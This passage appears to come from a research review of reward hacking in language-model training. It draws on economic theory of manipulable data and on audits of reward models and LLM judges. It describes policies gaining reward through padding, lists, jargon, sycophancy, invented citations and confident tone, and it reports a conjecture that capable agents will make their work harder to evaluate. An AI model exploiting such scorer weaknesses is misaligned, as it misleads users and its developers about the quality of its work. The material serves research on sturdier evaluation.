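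The employer counts the words perfectly, so there is no noise in this example. The loss arises because some of the effort that raises the count does nothing for the reader. Past data can hide this completely. If the writers who had the most figures also wrote the longest articles, word count would have predicted value very well until the employer started paying for it.

### Differences in gaming ability

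How much weight should a scorer give to data that people can manipulate? Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, gave each agent two traits. One is a natural level, which the designer of the scoring rule wants to know. The other is gaming ability, which governs how far the agent inflates the data in response to the rule. For a search engine, these might be a website's real relevance and its owner's skill at search engine optimization. In the simplest version,

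observed data = natural level + gaming ability × weight on the data

so the more heavily the designer relies on the data, the more gaming ability contaminates them. The table uses their example, in which the two traits are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The errors follow from their loss formula.

| How the designer sets the weight | Weight | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the data | 0 | 1.00 |
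| Fits the weight to data from before anyone gamed the rule | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keeps refitting to new data until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the weight with the smallest error | 0.59 | 0.29 |

In this example, a rule fitted to unmanipulated data does no better than ignoring the data. Refitting removes most of the error, and setting the weight slightly below the refitted value removes a little more. At the refitted weight of 0.68, the designer already makes the best use of the data it receives, so a small reduction loses almost no accuracy for given data, and it makes the data less manipulated. The designer then has to keep the lower weight of 0.59, even though a regression on the data produced under it would give a weight of 0.74.

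Training a reward model on comparisons of answers from before the run corresponds to the designer using a weight of 1. Retraining it on fresh comparisons of the trained policy's answers corresponds to the refitting procedure. According to the theory, length and formatting should get less weight than even the fresh comparisons support. Frankel and Kartik expect the reduction to be larger for features that are easier to manipulate. In the example above, tripling the standard deviation of gaming ability would lower the best weight from 0.59 to 0.33.

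In their model, gaming destroys information only when some website owners inflate their data more than others. If every website inflated its data by the same amount, the search engine could subtract a constant and recover the true ranking. Likewise, a policy that adds 200 words of padding to every answer doesn't change their ranking by length, but padding only some of them makes it harder to tell from length which answers have more substance. *Muddled Information*, a companion paper by Frankel and Kartik (2019), showed that as the stakes rise, an agent's actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural level.

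This is compatible with the job market example. Frankel and Kartik note that if cost depends only on quality, and falls as quality rises, the data can distinguish everyone by quality and a designer gains nothing by underweighting the data. Underweighting is worthwhile when ease of gaming varies for reasons unrelated to quality. That seems likely for citations, since a policy can probably invent a convincing reference more easily in cardiology than in a field with twenty researchers.

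The recommendation has exceptions. If gaming ability is itself valuable to the designer, as test preparation skills might be to a college, a heavier weight is optimal once the designer cares enough about that ability. In the example above, the switch comes when gaming ability accounts for about 38% of what the designer wants to know. Gamba and Hennesy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, found another exception when borrowers either inflate a figure by a fixed amount or leave it alone. A lender can sometimes do best by overweighting the figure until every borrower inflates it, and then subtracting that amount. The presence of a bulleted list is a similar yes/no feature, and GRPO already subtracts each group's average score. The scores would be no less accurate if every answer contained a list, but people would still have to read the lists.

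### Designing the scorer around costs

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) shows how a scorer that knows what every change costs can build those costs into its rule. In the paper's motivating example, the number of books in a home predicts success at school, but parents who learn that an admissions office counts books can fill an attic with unread ones. Acceptance is worth 2 to an applicant in the paper's model, so applicants change their data only if the change costs less than 2.

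Suppose books cost 0.02 each, and the office wants the children of families that owned more than 100 before the rule existed. It should require 200. A family with 101 books will buy the other 99 for 1.98, but a family with 100 won't spend the 2 it would need. The office ends up accepting exactly the families it wanted, although a family with 150 books has to buy 50 more even though it already owned more than 100.

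Hardt and colleagues proved that a threshold on cost is the best possible rule when costs are "separable", which roughly means that each state has its own cost and moving between states costs the difference. If each feature has a fixed cost per unit of change, the best rule weights the features in proportion to those costs. A feature that is free to change therefore gets no weight, however well it predicted quality beforehand.

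The theorem guarantees only that no other rule does better. If the features that are costly to change have nothing to do with quality, the best rule is to accept everyone or reject everyone. The scorer must also know the costs. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier even when its assumed costs were only roughly right and there was little gaming. But Hardt and colleagues proved that when costs have no convenient structure, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable in general.

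The office also makes mistakes if the price of books differs between families. Suppose some families pay half price. With the bar at 200, a half-price family that owns a single book can get in. Raising the bar to 300 corrects this but shuts out full-price families with between 101 and 200 books, whom the office wanted. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) found more generally that a scorer that must apply one rule to everybody wrongly accepts some people for whom manipulation is easy and wrongly rejects some for whom it is hard. Similarly, a scorer that credits plausible references would favor answers on topics where the policy can easily write them.

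### A distortion index for reward models

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied the multitask model directly to AI systems and tried to turn it into a forecast. They begin with five axioms:

- Quality has N dimensions, and N is at least two.
- The evaluation covers only K of these dimensions, and K is smaller than N.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
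- The agent has a limited total effort, B, to divide among the dimensions.
- When an agent can combine tools, the number of dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools, as well as with the number of tools.

Each dimension i has a true weight wᵢ, which is its value to the developer. If the evaluation covers it, it also has a reward weight rᵢ. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation drives the agent's behavior, as opposed to the developer's own aims. The agent then behaves as if each dimension had an effective weight of

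λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it

(1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not

Effort produces quality with diminishing returns, and the agent divides its effort to maximize the weighted sum. The main proposition is that the agent gives uncovered dimensions less effort than the developer would want, so the result is worth less than the best one available. In the proof, the ratio of a dimension's effective weight to its true weight is 1 − λ for every uncovered dimension and higher for every covered one. Because total effort is fixed, the agent shifts effort toward the dimensions with higher ratios.

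Wang and Huang call this ratio the distortion index. They argue that a developer can compute it before deployment by differentiating the reward model to find rᵢ and asking experts for wᵢ. By their account, the agent will put too much effort into a dimension if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. They apply this to flattery. If raters struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, the reward model trained on their ratings will overweight user satisfaction, and the agent will put too much effort into it.

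The fifth axiom leads to a separate result about agents with tools. Ten tools that all interact in pairs give at least 55 dimensions, and a hundred give at least 5,050. A developer who writes three checks per tool would cover 30 of the 55 but only 300 of the 5,050, so coverage falls from 55% to 6%. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking grows without bound as developers add tools. Their assumptions imply the fall in coverage but not the unbounded growth in reward hacking, because coverage counts every pair of tools equally and most of the uncovered pairs might matter very little. Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will start to put effort into making its work harder to evaluate.

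### Checking the index

The main proposition holds when every dimension receives some effort, but the claimed distortion can vanish when one receives none. Suppose quality in each dimension is ln(1 + e) for effort e, there is one unit of effort to divide, and the true weights are 10 for a covered dimension and 1 for an uncovered one. Even with all the effort already on the covered dimension, a little more there adds five times as much value as a little on the other. The developer and the agent would both put everything into the covered dimension, so there is no distortion. This contradicts the claim that some distortion is inevitable, although Wang and Huang write that such cases strengthen their conclusions.

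The rule about an index above 1 is wrong even under the paper's own conditions. For example, suppose quality is the square root of effort, and three dimensions have equal true weights and indices of 3, 1.2 and 0.5. These indices are possible in the model if λ is 0.5 and the evaluation doesn't cover the last dimension. Effort is then proportional to the square of the effective weight, so it is divided in the ratio 9 to 1.44 to 0.25.

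| Distortion index | Share of effort the developer would want | Share the agent gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 33% | 84% |
| 1.2 | 33% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 2% |

Under the rule, the dimension with an index of 1.2 should get too much effort, but it gets well under half of the right amount. With a fixed budget, a dimension gets too much effort only if its index is high compared with the others, and the dividing line here is about 1.89. The rule can also fail in the other direction. With just two dimensions of equal true weight and indices of 0.9 and 0.5, the one at 0.9 gets 76% of the effort when it should get half.

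The claim that a higher index means more effort also requires equal true weights, a condition Wang and Huang don't state. If one dimension has an index of 2 and a true weight of 1, its effective weight is 2. If another has an index of 1 and a true weight of 4, its effective weight is 4, and in the square-root model it receives 80% of the effort despite its lower index.

A bigger problem for the cost hypothesis is that this ranking assumes every dimension is equally easy to produce. Wang and Huang observe that formatting is easy to produce and factual accuracy is hard, and they warn that such differences can change the ranking, but their index has no term for them. We can add one by setting the amount of a feature to q = √(e/c), where c is the feature's cost. The agent then produces each feature in proportion to its effective weight divided by c.

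Suppose bullets and invented citations each have a true weight of 0.1, but the scorer gives them effective weights of 0.2 and 0.4. Their indices are then 2 and 4. If a citation takes eight times as much effort as a bullet, the agent produces bullets and citations in the ratio of 0.2 to 0.05. It therefore produces four times as many bullets as citations and spends twice as much total effort on them, although citations have the higher index.

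The index is still the better forecast of proportional increases. Relative to the amounts the developer would want, citations have increased by twice the factor that bullets have, and the costs cancel out of that comparison. For absolute increases, the weight-to-cost ratio is the better forecast.

As a feature's true weight approaches zero, though, its index grows without limit if the scorer credits it. The index is undefined for pure padding, so it cannot rank worthless features against each other, and these matter most for reward hacking. The ratio of reward weight to cost still ranks them. The ratio's exact form comes from the square root, so a different production curve would change the numbers.

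Harmful features cause a further difficulty. Wang and Huang give length as an example of a feature with an index above 1, because scores rise with length while the developer prefers concise answers. But that preference implies a negative true weight on length, which their model doesn't allow. If one enters −1 anyway, with a reward weight of 1 and λ at 0.5, the index is 0, lower than that of any uncovered dimension.

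The paper is also inconsistent about what an evaluation covers. In reply to the objection that a single reward model could judge everything at once, it argues that a scorer that outputs one number covers only one dimension. But its flattery example gives the same kind of scorer separate reward weights for accuracy and satisfaction. The index requires the reading implied by the flattery example, that a dimension counts as covered if the score responds to it.

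Measuring that response is harder than Wang and Huang suggest. A reward model can be differentiated with respect to its numerical inputs, but "factual accuracy" isn't one of them. A developer would need counterfactual pairs, or the perturbation tests that Wang and Huang propose for scorers whose workings are hidden. A developer can estimate λ only by observing the trained agent with and without evaluation, so the index can't be computed before training. Ranking the covered dimensions doesn't require λ, because the ranking depends only on reward weight divided by true weight. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't test even the corrected versions of these predictions.

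### Where a policy differs from a worker

We have to work out a policy's costs from its training, since it earns no wage and doesn't get tired. Under a KL penalty we can do this exactly, because the shift S a/β from the previous section is the shift a worker would choose if they earned a for each unit of the features and bore a personal cost of β times the KL divergence.

This makes Spence's condition measurable before a run. Suppose the untrained policy cites an apparently supporting source for one in five of its true claims and one in 500 of its false ones. Citing such a source every time would cost 1.6 nats for true claims and 6.2 for false ones. With a bonus of 3β, the optimal policy cites a source for 83% of true claims and 4% of false ones, so a citation remains a good sign of truth. With a bonus of 10β, it does so for nearly 100% of true claims and 98% of false ones, and a citation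 becomes almost useless as a sign of truth, as education does as a sign of ability when employers require too little of it. At the β used in *DeepSeek-R1*, 10β is only 0.01 points before GRPO's rescaling, so the difference in cost probably does little to keep citations informative under the optimal policy.

Workers in these economic models also know which signals they can send, but a policy has to come across a feature by chance before it can exploit it. A policy may therefore go an entire training run without exploiting a password that any job applicant would write on the form immediately.

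Another remedy, from Holmstrom and Milgrom, is to weaken all incentives when important tasks go unmeasured. In the word-count example, the writer did better work for the employer at half pay. But halving every score under GRPO changes nothing, because the normalization cancels it out. Developers who want weaker incentives have to raise the KL penalty or stop training sooner. Lowering the weight of one feature relative to the others still works.

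Most of these models also assume that people have a fixed quality, which the designer only wants to learn, whereas developers train a policy to improve it. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that their advice can reverse if the designer wants to encourage the behavior being measured. Giving length a low weight makes sense when most extra length is padding. Giving checked citations a low weight would make the score harder to game, but it would also reduce the policy's incentive to find sources.

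## Field studies of people gaming a score

In Hardt and colleagues' example, the admissions office can set the right cutoff only because it knows what a book costs. Few real scorers know what it costs people to change the features they reward. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured these costs in a field experiment in Kenya and built a scoring rule that accounts for them. An earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reported that this rule outperformed standard ones.

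### Paying people to change how they use their phones

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that score applicants partly on how they use their phones, and some borrowers have learned which habits count in their favor. Regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi and paid them every week.

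In control weeks, everyone who uploaded data received the same amount, so the researchers could see how people normally used their phones. In other weeks, each participant got an offer for one randomly chosen behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to 250. The researchers also varied the rate at random, and a few offers deducted money instead.

To calculate costs from people's responses, they assumed that each extra text or call in a week costs a person a fixed amount c more than the one before. Someone who earns 1 cent per text keeps sending extra texts until the next one would cost a cent, which happens after 1/c texts. So c is the payment per action divided by the resulting change in the weekly number of actions. The last column below is calculated from their estimates.

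| Behavior | Estimated c (US cents) | Extra actions a week at 1 cent each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people outside the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts were much easier to change than calls. The number of texts received was almost as easy to change as the number sent, perhaps because friends reply. Ease of change is comparable only between behaviors with similar units, since one more text is a smaller change to someone's week than one more correspondent. Some estimates are also noisy. A simpler regression estimated that people sent 24.5 extra texts for each cent of payment, with a standard error of 16.1. Overall, though, there was strong evidence that people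 changed the rewarded behaviors.

Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behavior about twice as easily as those at the 10th. Responses varied most from person to person for the behaviors that were easiest to change on average.

### A score that takes costs into account

The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners or intelligent. Each guess came from a rule that used at most three behaviors. The ordinary rule was fitted with LASSO, a regression method that keeps only the most useful predictors, as if people would keep behaving as they did in control weeks. The cost-aware rule used the weights expected to be most accurate after people changed their behavior in response to the rule, given their estimated costs of doing so.

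For income, the ordinary rule added 0.625 cents per call made, subtracted 0.395 cents per text sent and added 0.065 cents per text received. Calls had the largest weight, but a person could gain more by changing how many texts they sent. If a behavior has weight w and c measures how hard it is to change, a person changes it by w/c and gains w²/c. That gain is 0.8 cents for calls and 4.5 cents for texts sent. The cost-aware rule cut the weight on texts sent to 0.107, dropped texts received and added a deduction of 0.121 for evening texts. It lowered the weight on calls only slightly, to 0.542.

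Participants who saw the formula for this challenge sent 17.5 fewer texts on average and made 13.7 more calls. Both changes were in the rewarded direction, but with standard errors of 11.0 and 12.9, neither is distinguishable from zero. This challenge alone therefore can't show whether people did more to game the behavior that was easier to change. Pooling all the characteristics the app tried to guess gives better evidence. The table gives the root mean squared error, a typical gap between what a rule would pay people and the payment their real characteristics warranted.

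| Condition | Ordinary rule | Cost-aware rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control weeks, no reward for gaming | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rewards, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rewards, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When participants could see the formula, the cost-aware rule's error was 11% smaller (p = 0.021). Its error was slightly larger in the control weeks, because the rule gives up some accuracy on ungamed data. For income alone, the improvement was 5% and could easily be chance (p = 0.495).

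The 11% probably overstates the gain on a typical target, because Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) favored characteristics for which the two rules differed enough to compare, as they explain in an online appendix. Their cost model was better at ranking rules than at predicting the size of the damage. For the ordinary rule with its formula shown, it predicted an error of $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64.

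Average costs alone were not enough to predict the rules' errors. When the researchers removed the unexplained differences in gaming ability from their model, it predicted those errors no better than assuming that nobody would respond. This agrees with Frankel and Kartik's argument that gaming destroys information when some people inflate their data more than others.

A designer could leave out every behavior that is easy to change, but in simulations this sometimes made the predictions worse, because such behaviors can still be informative. When the ordinary rule was retrained on each round of gamed data, its accuracy came close to that of a rule that accounts for how hard each behavior is to change after about four rounds, then declined.

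Guessing the costs would save the expense of an experiment. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, 13 of them experts, how Kenyans would respond to various payments. The correlation between the guessed and measured costs was only 0.30. For instance, respondents expected received texts to be much harder to change than sent ones. In simulations, a rule based on the guesses achieved about 80% of the improvement that measured costs gave for income, but none of it for intelligence.

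### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

Changing a feature stayed about equally hard throughout the Kenyan experiment. On Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off jobs, writing a tailored application became far easier. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the site added its own tool for writing applications in April 2023.

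A language model measured tailoring by grading each application 0, 1 or 2 on nine criteria. Five concerned the particular job, such as whether the applicant had read the details and understood the goal. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific criteria counted double, but an application earned nothing on them if it was nearly a copy of another by the same person. The total ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's grades matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other.

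Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring helped an applicant as much as bidding $25.67 less, on jobs where the average bid was about $149. In applications from late March 2024 onward, it helped as much as bidding $14.85 less. The standard deviation also grew from 3.0 to 4.6 points, so the value of a single point fell even more, by almost two-thirds.

Employers had good reason to care less about tailoring. Before ChatGPT, applications that took longer to write tended to score higher, even when comparing applications by the same person. Hired workers who had spent longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. These differences reflected little effort, since the average application took under a minute and a half. Applications written with the site's tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for applications before ChatGPT, but among the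 tool-written ones, those that took longer tended to score lower. In the later period, tailoring no longer predicted five-star completion. Time spent still predicted it, but employers couldn't see how long an applicant had taken.

Spence's condition predicts this, because the tool made tailoring easy for everyone. In another study of the same site, Cui, Dias and Ye found that workers who had been poor writers improved their letters the most. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%, and employers relied more on past reviews, which a text generator can't supply.

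These changes were observed, but other things changed at the same time. For example, the number of applications per job more than doubled. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market, fitted it to data from before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if applicants could not signal through writing. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

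Nobody has observed that shift in hiring. The model estimates each worker's ability from their bid and the time they spent, and the simulated market is more extreme than the real one, where employers still gave tailoring some weight. Part of the effect also comes from prices, because more able workers tended to have higher costs of doing the job, so employers who choose more by price end up with less able workers.

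### A second test in Chicago

Chicago began holding its schools accountable for test scores in 1996–97 and put 71 elementary schools on probation that year. Teachers and administrators in such schools were soon extremely worried about their jobs, according to Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*. Jacob (2005) found in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* that math and reading scores then rose sharply compared with both earlier trends and other large Midwestern districts.

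The state also ran an exam with no stakes, and scores on it did not rise as much. Jacob attributes the rise on the high-stakes test largely to skills specific to that test and to students trying harder. Students may have learned nothing new if they only tried harder. If teachers drilled the test's own kinds of question, students learned something, though it was narrower than the scores suggested.

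Teachers also responded by placing more students in special education, holding some back preemptively and shifting time away from science and social studies. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year, and that fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how often they did so.

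These studies did not measure how much effort each response took a teacher, so they can't show whether the easiest ones spread fastest. They are useful for the cost hypothesis mainly because they compare scores with those on a test that nobody had reason to game. Developers can make the same comparison by keeping a second scorer out of training, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel of models.

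### Measuring a policy's costs the same way

The Kenyan method of paying for one behavior at a time would be easier to use on a language model than on people. A developer could copy the starting policy, add a small bonus for one feature, train briefly and measure how much the feature changes. Each trial would start from a fresh copy, whereas a person may remember last week's offer. Sampling thousands of answers would also help measure side effects, such as how many bullets appear when the bonus is only for length. In Kenya, about 95% of the estimated side effects were indistinguishable from zero, and the researchers left them out of their rules.

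If training uses a KL penalty, c for a feature that varies by degree is β divided by the feature's variance, which gives a prediction to check. In the earlier example, answer length had a standard deviation of 100 tokens and β was 0.5, so c is 0.00005 and a bonus of 0.001 per token should lengthen answers by 20 tokens. A very different result would suggest that something outside the formula matters, such as the parameters that prompts share.

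If the bonus were the only reward, GRPO's normalization would cancel out the bonus's size, so the developer would have to add it to the ordinary score or turn off the normalization.

Measuring how much effort people need to change a feature is a poor substitute for these trials. A freelancer needed a minute or two to tailor an application, but a language model can do it in seconds. A human rater who takes tailored text as a sign of care may therefore reward something that takes the model almost no effort.

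When Kenyan participants could see a rule's formula, 75% of the estimated changes in their behavior went in the rewarded direction, compared with 39% when they couldn't. A policy learns only from the scores of the answers it samples, so a short trial can be misleading for a rare feature. Under the policy-gradient equation from earlier, a trial lasting 50/d would raise a feature from 1% of answers to 16%, but would raise one that starts at 0.1% only to 0.11%. The developer might conclude that the rarer feature is practically impossible to change, although it would reach half of all answers after about 506/d.

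A single policy has no direct counterpart to the differences between people that accounted for much of the Kenyan rule's advantage. The nearest equivalent is that a feature may be easier to change on some prompts than on others. If padding were equally easy to add on every prompt, the Kenyan method would barely reduce its weight, so a developer who borrows the method has to count the burden padding puts on readers as well as the scorer's errors.

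## Audits of reward models and judges: which features earn unearned credit

A short training trial with a small bonus for a feature would show how easily a policy changes that feature. Whether training rewards the change depends on the scorer, which developers can study without training anything by giving it answers and comparing the scores. They then have to separate the credit for the feature itself from the credit for whatever usually comes with it, and decide how much of the feature's own credit is deserved.

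### Why correlations mislead

The obvious audit splits a set of scored answers into those with the feature and those without, then compares their average scores. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed that this comparison can be badly misleading. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. There is no evident reason for a review's first letter to affect its reward score, yet the comparison showed a penalty for starting with a vowel, which grew as they added more typos.

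Preference data has the same problem, because a good answer is often longer, better organized and more heavily formatted all at once. Statistical controls help somewhat. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed votes on French chatbot answers and found that the associations of headers and lists with winning each fell by about 60% after controlling for other kinds of formatting. But analysts can control only for what has been measured, and there is no ready measure of an answer's quality.

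### Rewriting an answer twice

Counterfactual pairs avoid the problem if they differ in only one feature. Researchers usually ask a language model to write the second version and change only that feature, but the model often changes other things too. For example, GPT-4o, which Reber and colleagues used, nearly always corrected typos.

One misspelled review used by Reber and colleagues began with a vowel and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would attribute the two-point increase to the first letter. Reber and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the second version to begin with a vowel again, and this third version also scored −5.6. Both rewrites have the same corrected spelling, so the zero difference between their scores isolates the effect of the first letter.

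This double rewriting is the core of RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators). It gives the right answer on average if the rewriter makes the same kinds of side changes in both directions and the credit for those changes doesn't depend on the feature under test. Typo correction fits the first condition well. Length may not, since the rewriter may add facts when it lengthens an answer and delete them when it shortens one. The estimate for length would then include credit for the facts.

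RATE also separately estimates the effects of adding a feature to answers that lack it and of removing it from answers that have it. The two estimates can differ substantially, and forecasting what a policy will start doing requires the estimate for adding.

For several leading reward models of the time, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than the simple comparison did. Reber and colleagues suggested that length bias might be mainly an artifact of that comparison.

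### Five features judged by scorers and by people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE to audit five features:

- length
- structure, such as list formatting
- jargon
- sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user's framing
- vagueness, meaning many general statements instead of a few specific ones

For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o write a pair of answers to each of 100 questions. They tested four open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same preference data, and three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three people also judged each pair by majority vote. The researchers themselves judged the vagueness pairs, which answered technical questions about language processing, and paid crowd workers judged the rest.

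Skew is the share of pairs in which a scorer prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is the share in which the scorer and the human majority disagree. The table gives averages for the four reward models. The limit for length follows from the five-feature average of 39.4%.

| Feature | Reward models preferred more of it | People preferred more of it | Miscalibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
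| Lists | 89.5% | About as often | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 44% |
| Sycophancy | Somewhat less often than people | About 50% | 40.6% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | Over 50% |

The reward models favored lists far more strongly than any other feature, but so did people, and lists had the lowest miscalibration. By contrast, the reward models chose the version with more jargon slightly less than half the time, so a developer who looked only at skew would see no problem, but people chose it only a fifth of the time. A high reward weight is therefore evidence of unearned credit only if it exceeds the weight that people give the feature, or that the feature deserves by some better standard.

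The low disagreement on lists, though, is partly a result of how often the list was chosen. Two raters who each picked the list in a random 89.5% of pairs would disagree on only 19% of them. For jargon, random choices at the two rates in the table would differ in 49% of pairs, and the reward models did no better than that. Their choices apparently carried no information about which jargon-heavy answers people would accept. For length, random choices would differ in 53% of pairs. The reward models did better than that, so they could partly distinguish the longer answers that people liked from those they didn't.

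The LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also preferred the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how an increase in each feature correlated with which answer was chosen. The correlation averaged +0.36 for reward models, which tended to choose answers with more of these features, and −0.12 for people, who had a slight tendency to choose answers with less of them.

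The difference seems to come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none, compared with only 20.9% for pairs in which jargon was the main difference. One likely explanation is that jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise, and a reward model can't easily separate the two. In the same training sample, annotators had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none.

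### Where people are a poor standard

Human preference is only a stand-in for quality. The instructions told the crowd workers to pay close attention to content and formatting but didn't ask them to check facts. If people and reward models both overrate lists, this audit will show close agreement and won't reveal the flaw.

The human verdicts were also noisy. On the paper's measure of agreement, three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%. Agreement was only 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, so some of the miscalibration on those features must come from the people. It was higher for lists (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%).

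Some pairs also differed in more than the intended feature. In the paper's example of added length, the longer answer about exercise recommends at least 30 minutes a day, which is useful information rather than padding. The appendix also prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing lists should be. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers ran the instruction as printed, the list figures don't measure the effect of lists.

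### Teaching a reward model to ignore a feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to fix the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the answer without it. They used 500 to 1,000 examples per feature, which for lists and jargon included some ordinary pairs.

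Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by 22.7 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.0. Miscalibration fell by 3.4 points for length and rose by 4.7 for lists and 3.8 for sycophancy, but none of these three changes is distinguishable from zero.

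The added examples always put the feature in the losing answer, so they teach the reward model to mark the feature down. That helps with jargon, which the reward models overrated, but not with lists, where they already matched people. Developers using this fix should first measure how far the reward model's preferences differ from people's on each feature.

### When the worse answer gets the feature

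Another kind of audit adds the feature to the worse of two answers. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes one such benchmark, RM-Bench, whose hard comparisons pair a plain correct answer with a longer or more heavily formatted wrong one.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, did this for a wider range of features. They started with pairs of answers in which human annotators had marked the better one. They had a language model remove a feature from the better answer and add it to the worse one, and kept only the pairs in which a stronger model still agreed with the annotators. They then measured the share of a scorer's originally correct judgments that became wrong. The table gives this share for six of their 18 scorers.

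| Scorer | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (judge) | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (judge) | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 10.6% |
| o4-mini (judge) | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (judge) | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (reward model) | 22.2% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 6.6% |
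| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 3.6% |

All six date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may do better.

Small percentages in this table mean little, because rewriting an answer flips some close judgments whichever feature is changed. Across all twelve biases that Zhou and colleagues tested, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct judgments became wrong, but 291 of its wrong ones became correct. Such noise could easily account for the model's 3.1% for citations, but is much less likely to explain its 22.1% for formatting.

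Accuracy on ordinary pairs predicted these weaknesses poorly. Two of the reward models each judged about 83% of pairs correctly before any rewriting, but the added features overturned 23% of one model's correct judgments and 11% of the other's.

### Length

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how length affects reward models' choices on grade-school math problems, where correctness isn't a matter of taste. They paired correct solutions with wrong ones, both averaging 170 to 185 words, then had a language model expand the correct solutions to about 480 words. An older reward model, built on DeBERTa, chose the correct solution 49.5% of the time before the expansion and 83.7% after. The accuracy of four newer reward models fell by 7.5 to 25 percentage points.

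The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. But an 8-billion-parameter language model wrote the expansions, and it may have introduced errors that account for part of the drop.

One of the four was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the last model in the table above. Across varied answers from a general benchmark, its scores rose with length (correlation 0.27). A developer who saw only that correlation would expect training to lengthen answers, but in the math test extra length lowered the score. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, lengthening the worse answer and shortening the better one misled the same model in 15.5% of cases, so the direction of its length bias may depend on the kind of question. We therefore can't expect length to rise early under every scorer.

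### Confident tone and hedging

The evidence on hedging is more consistent. Leng and colleagues studied how reward models score answers with a confidence rating attached, and Fein and colleagues cite them for a common bias against expressing uncertainty. In their own test, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When they hedged only the correct answer, the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points, with drops ranging from 9.4 to 30.6.

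The newer Skywork model, which then led a public leaderboard of reward models, scored a hedged correct answer above a blunt wrong one only 46% of the time on a broad set of exam questions and 27% of the time on grade-school math. Scoring the blunt wrong answer higher rewards confidence over correctness, though some penalty for hedging a correct answer is reasonable because a direct answer is more useful. When both answers were wrong, the model scored the hedged one higher at most 10% of the time on each of the four test sets.

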